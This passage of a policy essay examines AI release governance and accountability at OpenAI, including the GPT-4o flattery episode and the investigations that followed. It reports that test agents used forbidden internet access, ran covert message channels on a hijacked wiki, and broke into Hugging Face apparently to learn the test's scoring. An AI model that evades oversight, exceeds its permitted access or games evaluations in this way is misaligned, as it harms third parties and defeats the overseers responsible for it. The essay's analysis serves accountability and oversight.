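The power to block the launch might have changed the result, depending on when testers were allowed to use it. If they could block only models that failed a formal test, they could not have stopped this one, because no formal test measured flattery. They would have needed the right to stop a launch on a hunch. Even then they might not have used it, since OpenAI reported that some were more concerned about tone and style than about flattery. People who think a model is slightly off may also hesitate to halt a project that many colleagues have spent months on.

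A power to delay is easier to use than a power to refuse. Testers who felt uneasy could hold the model for two weeks while someone built a test for whatever bothered them. OpenAI's review of the episode counted five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. If testers had delayed three of them for two weeks each and only one had turned out to be harmful, the two false alarms would have left users with slightly older software for four weeks in total. Two weeks would probably have been enough to prepare a flattery test for the GPT-4o update, since a rival had published one in 2022.

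OpenAI's later promise to "explicitly approve model behavior for each launch" is the right one, but it doesn't specify who gives the approval or who can overrule it. Then in August 2025 the company moved the Model Behavior group into post-training. The testers may learn more about each model there, but they now answer to the head of the team whose work they judge, as NASA's safety staff did before 2003.

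When OpenAI withdrew the update, it went back to a March version that it already knew was too flattering. A reviewer who could block only launches could not have blocked this decision, because returning to an old model is not a launch. Yet far more people were exposed to the March version than to the update, and for longer. The reviewer's authority has to cover which model people are using, whether it is new or old.

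### What the remedy can damage

Reviewers outside the product line may know less about the product. Model Behavior noticed something wrong with the update because its members worked every day on how the chatbot talks. A separate department that received only the finished model and its test results would probably have approved it. Companies can reduce the problem by keeping reviewers beside the product team but having someone else set their pay, much as Boeing did with its engineers. OpenAI's outside assessors work on its premises for a similar reason, though people who share an office for years also tend to become friends, which can make reviewers less independent.

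Reviewers can also lose their influence. In 2005 Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and colleagues built a computer simulation of NASA's new technical authority. In most runs the authority kept risk low for a long time, but in others its influence rose quickly and then collapsed. Even in the successful runs, as problems became rarer, managers came to see safety as solved and moved money and good people elsewhere. The results depend on the model's assumptions, but the pattern is believable, because a reviewer who prevents every accident has none to cite when asking for money.

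Developers may take less care if they expect a reviewer to catch their mistakes. Suppose they find and fix 80 per cent of serious faults on their own, leaving 20 per cent in the model. A reviewer who catches half of the remaining faults cuts this to 10 per cent. But if the developers relax and fix only 50 per cent, the same reviewer lets through 25 per cent, which is worse for users than having no reviewer. In this example, the reviewer helps only if developers still fix more than 60 per cent of the faults themselves.

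How much developers relax when a reviewer can block a release is unknown. People do less when they share a task, but in the experiments with teams of AI agents, adding a safety lead who could change any file generally made the results safer. Measure 8.1 sensibly addresses the danger that developers will relax by making the heads of research and product owners of the risk. If a harmful model gets past the reviewer, those heads should have to explain why they built it, and the reviewer should have to explain the approval. The company should not let the product head use the safety team's approval as an excuse.

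A broader objection is that each new reviewer, committee and form makes it harder for anyone to act. Frimpong (2026), in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, argues that heavier regulation of AI can increase an organization's visible governance while reducing its real control. The paper proposes four ways this happens. Authority scatters among compliance, legal, risk and technical departments. Some of the new bodies are symbolic and don't influence important decisions. Control passes to outside technology suppliers. And the people who could step in become unable to, which Frimpong calls authority paralysis.

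Frimpong offers this as a hypothesis. The paper contains no data, and its propositions are for later researchers to test. It is mainly about banks, hospitals and other organizations that buy AI from suppliers whose workings they can't see. The point about suppliers hardly applies to a company that trains its own models, but the point about scattered authority does apply to OpenAI, where an advisory group, a head of safety, two parent boards, an Irish board and a committee all have some part in overseeing the same model.

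One of Frimpong's examples of symbolic governance is an advisory committee without a veto, so the paper is a stronger argument against advisers than against reviewers who can block a release. A company that replaced three advisory bodies with one person who could stop a launch would have fewer formal governance bodies but more control over releases. But if it gave each of six departments a veto, it might be unable to ship an urgent repair. Release rules should therefore make it easier to stop or withdraw a model than to launch one.

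The hypothesis is partly testable, because a company can measure how long a warning takes to reach someone who will act on it. If that time gets longer as the company adds reviewers, Frimpong is right about that company. At OpenAI in 2026, the test was running again ten days after staff had connected the suspicious activity with it.

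## Can outsiders find out who decided what?

Nobody outside OpenAI seems to know who let the hacking test continue in June 2026 after staff had linked suspicious activity to it. Naming an owner or giving a reviewer blocking power helps outsiders only if there is evidence of what those people knew, said and did. Without that evidence, a regulator can question the company but can't tell whether an engineer proposed a bad change, a reviewer missed it, or an executive went ahead despite a warning.

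Asking people afterwards is a poor substitute for evidence from the time. In a 1975 study by the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth, people estimated the chances of various outcomes before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union. They later tended to remember giving higher chances than they actually had to events they believed had happened. After a bad launch, a tester may sincerely remember a vague unease as a clear warning, while an executive may sincerely remember hearing only a remark about tone.

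### What a decision record would contain

A decision record is a short document, completed before a release, that explains the decision to someone who was not there. A record for an imaginary update to a chatbot might look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| What the company is releasing | The exact version, the four changes in it, and who proposed each one |
| Tests | Results for the finished version, plus "nobody has tested for flattery" |
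| Reviewers' views | "Feels too eager to please. I would wait two weeks." (lead tester) |
| Decision | Head of product, 3 March, after reading the trial results and the tester's comment |
| Reasons for rejecting objections | "Users preferred it, and the tester could not point to a failed test." |
| When to reconsider | Head of safety reviews complaints after one week and can withdraw the version |

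Most companies probably already have the list of changes and the test results in their software logs. The reasons for rejecting an objection are most likely to be missing, because the person who rejects it has the least incentive to write them down. Staff should be able to add to the record later but not change existing entries. The company could also set its release software to block a launch until the record is complete. Otherwise busy people will fill it in a week later, when they already know how the launch went.

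Records can also make people defensive, as some British bankers reported under the Senior Managers Regime. A reviewer who lists thirty remote dangers is safe from criticism but makes the one that matters hard to find. Asking each reviewer to put their most serious worry first would help.

### What the investigations of the break-in found

OpenAI, independent researchers and several American states have all investigated the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report and a summary, both fairly frank about the sequence of events. In late May, an internal team noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using an unauthorised message board. On 27 June the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop, and on 5 July, after the server crash, security staff opened an incident. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident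 and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders handling that incident did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI connected its agents with the break-in only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

One team therefore had information in May that the leaders needed in July. The technical report identifies these people only by role, such as "an internal team" and "on-call response staff". It doesn't name the unit that set up the tests or the person who approved running them with reduced safeguards. The on-call staff gave advice, which implies that someone else could decide, but the report mentions no such person, and perhaps nobody thought the decision was theirs.

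OpenAI now plans to "clarify decision rights" for such incidents, including who can pause a test and who can approve restarting it, which suggests that these rights were unclear before. It also now expects staff to pause the activity if they receive a severe alert and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false. It is also developing software to end a test if nobody responds. That should help even when people disagree about who is in charge, because the test would stop if nobody acted.

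When the technical report came out, OpenAI was still reviewing how its staff had responded to the early signs, and it admitted that some of those signs could have triggered earlier action. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that the report omits the prompt, the instructions that researchers gave the agents. The prompt would be the most direct evidence of what people had asked the agents to do.

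The independent researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They also studied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including the agents' reasoning. They concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked. Fifteen states had written to OpenAI earlier that month that the agents meant to steal an answer key, so the researchers' findings improved the public account of the agents' motives.

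The researchers could explain much less about the motives of OpenAI's staff. METR and OpenAI had agreed on seven questions, such as which models took part, what instructions they received and how they reasoned. None of them covered who had set up or approved the tests. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and of its own investigation. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the researchers' report, though they wrote that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. The researchers had too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. They could not rule out that it had misled them.

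Outsiders can read some of the agents' reasoning during the attack on Hugging Face, but not any manager's reasoning when the tests resumed. The fuller investigation that METR recommends might not fill this gap. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the investigation would examine which safeguards were active and whether particular training runs had taught the models to misbehave. The findings would bring investigators closer to the responsible staff, but someone would still have to ask who made the decisions.

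Government lawyers have tried to find out by serving subpoenas on OpenAI. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) orders the company to identify, by 14 September, every employee, officer and agent involved in the Hugging Face break-in or in the testing that led to it. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that California had served its own subpoena by early October. California later sued, alleging that OpenAI had withheld information. Delaware, which had approved OpenAI's restructuring a year earlier, has also served a subpoena, according to Baker's *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (2026). Hugging Face had reported the break-in to law enforcement before anyone knew that OpenAI's agents were behind it, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

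None of these accounts identifies the people or units that set up and approved the tests, and they describe those who watched the tests only by role. The states may know more than they have published, since answers to a subpoena go to the attorney general. cep's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* points out that everything the public knows so far depends on what two companies were willing to disclose. The think tank contrasts this with aviation, where independent investigators also examine test-flight accidents.

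### Rules that make companies keep records

The EU's code of practice for advanced AI models gives a good reason to keep records before anything goes wrong. The European Commission explains that information about a serious incident is often scattered, and that a company may lose or overwrite it before learning of the incident. Companies that sign the code must describe in their safety frameworks how they allocate responsibility for serious risks, and must log how and why they change a framework. They must also keep track of the key decisions they make in assessing and reducing these risks, so that they can show the EU's AI Office, which supervises the most advanced models, that they have followed the code.

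After a serious incident, the code requires a root cause analysis. It should describe the model outputs that led to the harm and what contributed to them, including any safeguards that failed. The first report is due within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm (five for a serious cybersecurity breach). Under the code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies a little less reluctant to report.

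These duties could still leave the decision-makers unidentified. A company could record its key decisions without naming the people who made them, and an analysis of a failed safeguard could cover only the software. The AI Office would have to ask who decided to rely on that safeguard and what they had heard about its weaknesses. The public might never learn the answer, because companies must give these records to the AI Office, not to the public.

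One of the first known tests came after OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki in spring 2026 to exchange messages. The company has filed an incident report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The European Commission's spokesperson would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI met its duty to report without undue delay.

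The main duties in California's 2025 law SB 53 apply to the largest AI developers. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including their internal governance, and explain any significant change to it within 30 days. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which publishes only anonymised summaries. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement agency, within 24 hours.

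As passed, SB 53 might not have required a report on the Hugging Face break-in. Its definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophes, and nobody was hurt. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking ability, not deception, so a lawyer could argue for or against a duty to report.

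SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers. Employees who handle critical safety risks may report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general or to certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. But the law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. An engineer who knew who had restarted the July tests might have qualified for protection, but a tester worried about a flattering chatbot probably would not have. Other California law protects employees who report illegal conduct.

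### Candour and blame

Many software companies hold blameless reviews after a failure. Staff describe what they did and why it seemed sensible, and the company promises not to punish honest mistakes. An on-call engineer who expects to lose their job for leaving a test running will say as little as possible, and the company won't learn why the decision looked reasonable on 27 June. OpenAI's use of roles instead of names fits this practice, but a company expecting lawsuits would do the same.

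Some evidence suggests that candour depends on how managers treat staff. In a 1996 study of hospital units, Harvard researcher Amy Edmondson was surprised to find that better-led teams had higher recorded rates of medication errors. She thought this was because their members were more willing to report mistakes. So if a company has few recorded objections to its launches, its models may be safe, or its staff may be afraid to object.

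Blameless reviews are harder to defend when someone knowingly took a serious risk. In *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), the psychologist James Reason argued for a "just culture", in which people can report mistakes safely but know which conduct the organization won't tolerate. David Marx, who developed the idea for hospitals, recommended consoling people who make a slip, coaching those who have drifted into risky habits, and disciplining those who consciously disregard a substantial danger.

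Investigators can ask whether another competent person with the same training and information would have done the same. If most on-call engineers would have left the test running, disciplining the one on duty would be unfair and would teach the company nothing. Investigators should then ask who wrote the instructions for on-call staff, and why the team that noticed the problem in May didn't pass it on.

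Sidney Dekker, who has written on just culture, objects that the important question is who draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct. In a company, managers usually draw it, and they may find it convenient to call a junior employee's conduct reckless and their own a reasonable judgement. Hindsight makes this worse, because the same decision looks more careless after a disaster. A decision record helps because investigators can compare the decision with what the person knew at the time.

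Aviation partly separates learning from mistakes and assigning blame for them. Since the 1970s, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA. If they report within ten days, the regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation that was not a crime and did not cause an accident. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents to prevent more of them, and the law bars the use of its conclusions in lawsuits for damages. Victims, regulators and prosecutors can still pursue those responsible, but they must make their own case.

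AI companies have nothing similar, so they often write one document to teach engineers and reassure customers without helping people who sue. Outside investigators are under pressure too. Wijk and colleagues admit that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some judgement calls in drafting their report, though they stand by its conclusions.

Government demands can also discourage candour. Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI who has ever raised a concern about the safety of any model test, with no limit on dates. The list would help investigators find witnesses, but employees may hesitate to object if their employer could have to give the state their names. The 15 states' letter had asked OpenAI to ensure that nobody suffered for protected whistleblowing, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI who raised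 a safety concern*. With that protection, employees might even find a written objection reassuring, as evidence that they spoke up.

Accountability requires that consequences be possible, so a blameless review isn't enough. It still seems best to hold one and let a separate body, such as a board committee or regulator, consider consequences. Staff who promptly report their own mistakes should get the most protection. Executives who overrule a warning need much less, because they chose deliberately and had time to write down their reasons.

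### The lawyers' two jobs

Before a launch, a company's lawyers help it avoid harm by explaining what the law requires. After a harm, they defend the company, which can mean keeping documents from people trying to find out what happened. In American law, attorney-client privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications with its lawyers made to obtain legal advice. The privilege is useful because managers might stop consulting lawyers if they feared that every question would come out in court.

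Attorney-client privilege does not cover the underlying facts, as the US Supreme Court explained in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). An engineer who told a company lawyer about an alert can still be made to testify about the alert. But investigators often need documents to know what to ask, and a company can route much of its investigation through lawyers. OpenAI's technical report describes outside specialists, including the security firm CrowdStrike, as "retained to assist counsel". Companies commonly use this arrangement after a cyberattack, and it may let them claim confidentiality for some of the specialists' work.

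The practice also causes problems inside the company. In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), the legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues reported from interviews that lawyers sometimes discourage investigators from writing a final report or sharing recommendations widely, so the engineers who need to fix the problem may learn less. Courts don't always let companies withhold these reports. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over an outside firm's report on a data breach, because the bank would have commissioned a similar report for business reasons.

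Legal advice is harder to separate from business advice when lawyers take part in the decision, as OpenAI's do when the company considers reporting a user to the police. If a lawyer writes that the law does not require a report, that is legal advice, but a warning in the same email that a report would cause bad publicity probably isn't. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, the families and OpenAI may argue over such emails line by line.

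Companies can lose attorney-client privilege by relying on it too selectively. In November 2025 a federal magistrate judge ruled that OpenAI had waived privilege and ordered it to hand over its in-house lawyers' communications about deleting data from a pirate library. The case is about copyright, and OpenAI said it would appeal. Bloomberg Law's *In Rare Move, OpenAI Must Share Lawyer Records* (2025) called such orders extraordinarily rare, so people investigating an ordinary decision to release a model can't count on getting one.

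A company that wants to be answerable can record its legal department's decisions separately from its legal advice. The decision record would state whether the department approved the release and on what conditions, while the detailed advice stayed in a confidential document. Managers would have to give their own reasons for launching instead of writing "approved by Legal". Alabama's subpoena requires something similar from OpenAI after the fact. For each document it withholds, the company must list the author, recipients, date, subject and basis for withholding it. The state could then learn who asked a lawyer about stopping the tests, and when, without reading the advice.

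Attorney-client privilege belongs to the company, not the employee. If an engineer speaks freely to a company lawyer about their part in a harmful release, the company can later waive the privilege and give the lawyer's notes to a prosecutor, while keeping the legal advice its executives received confidential.
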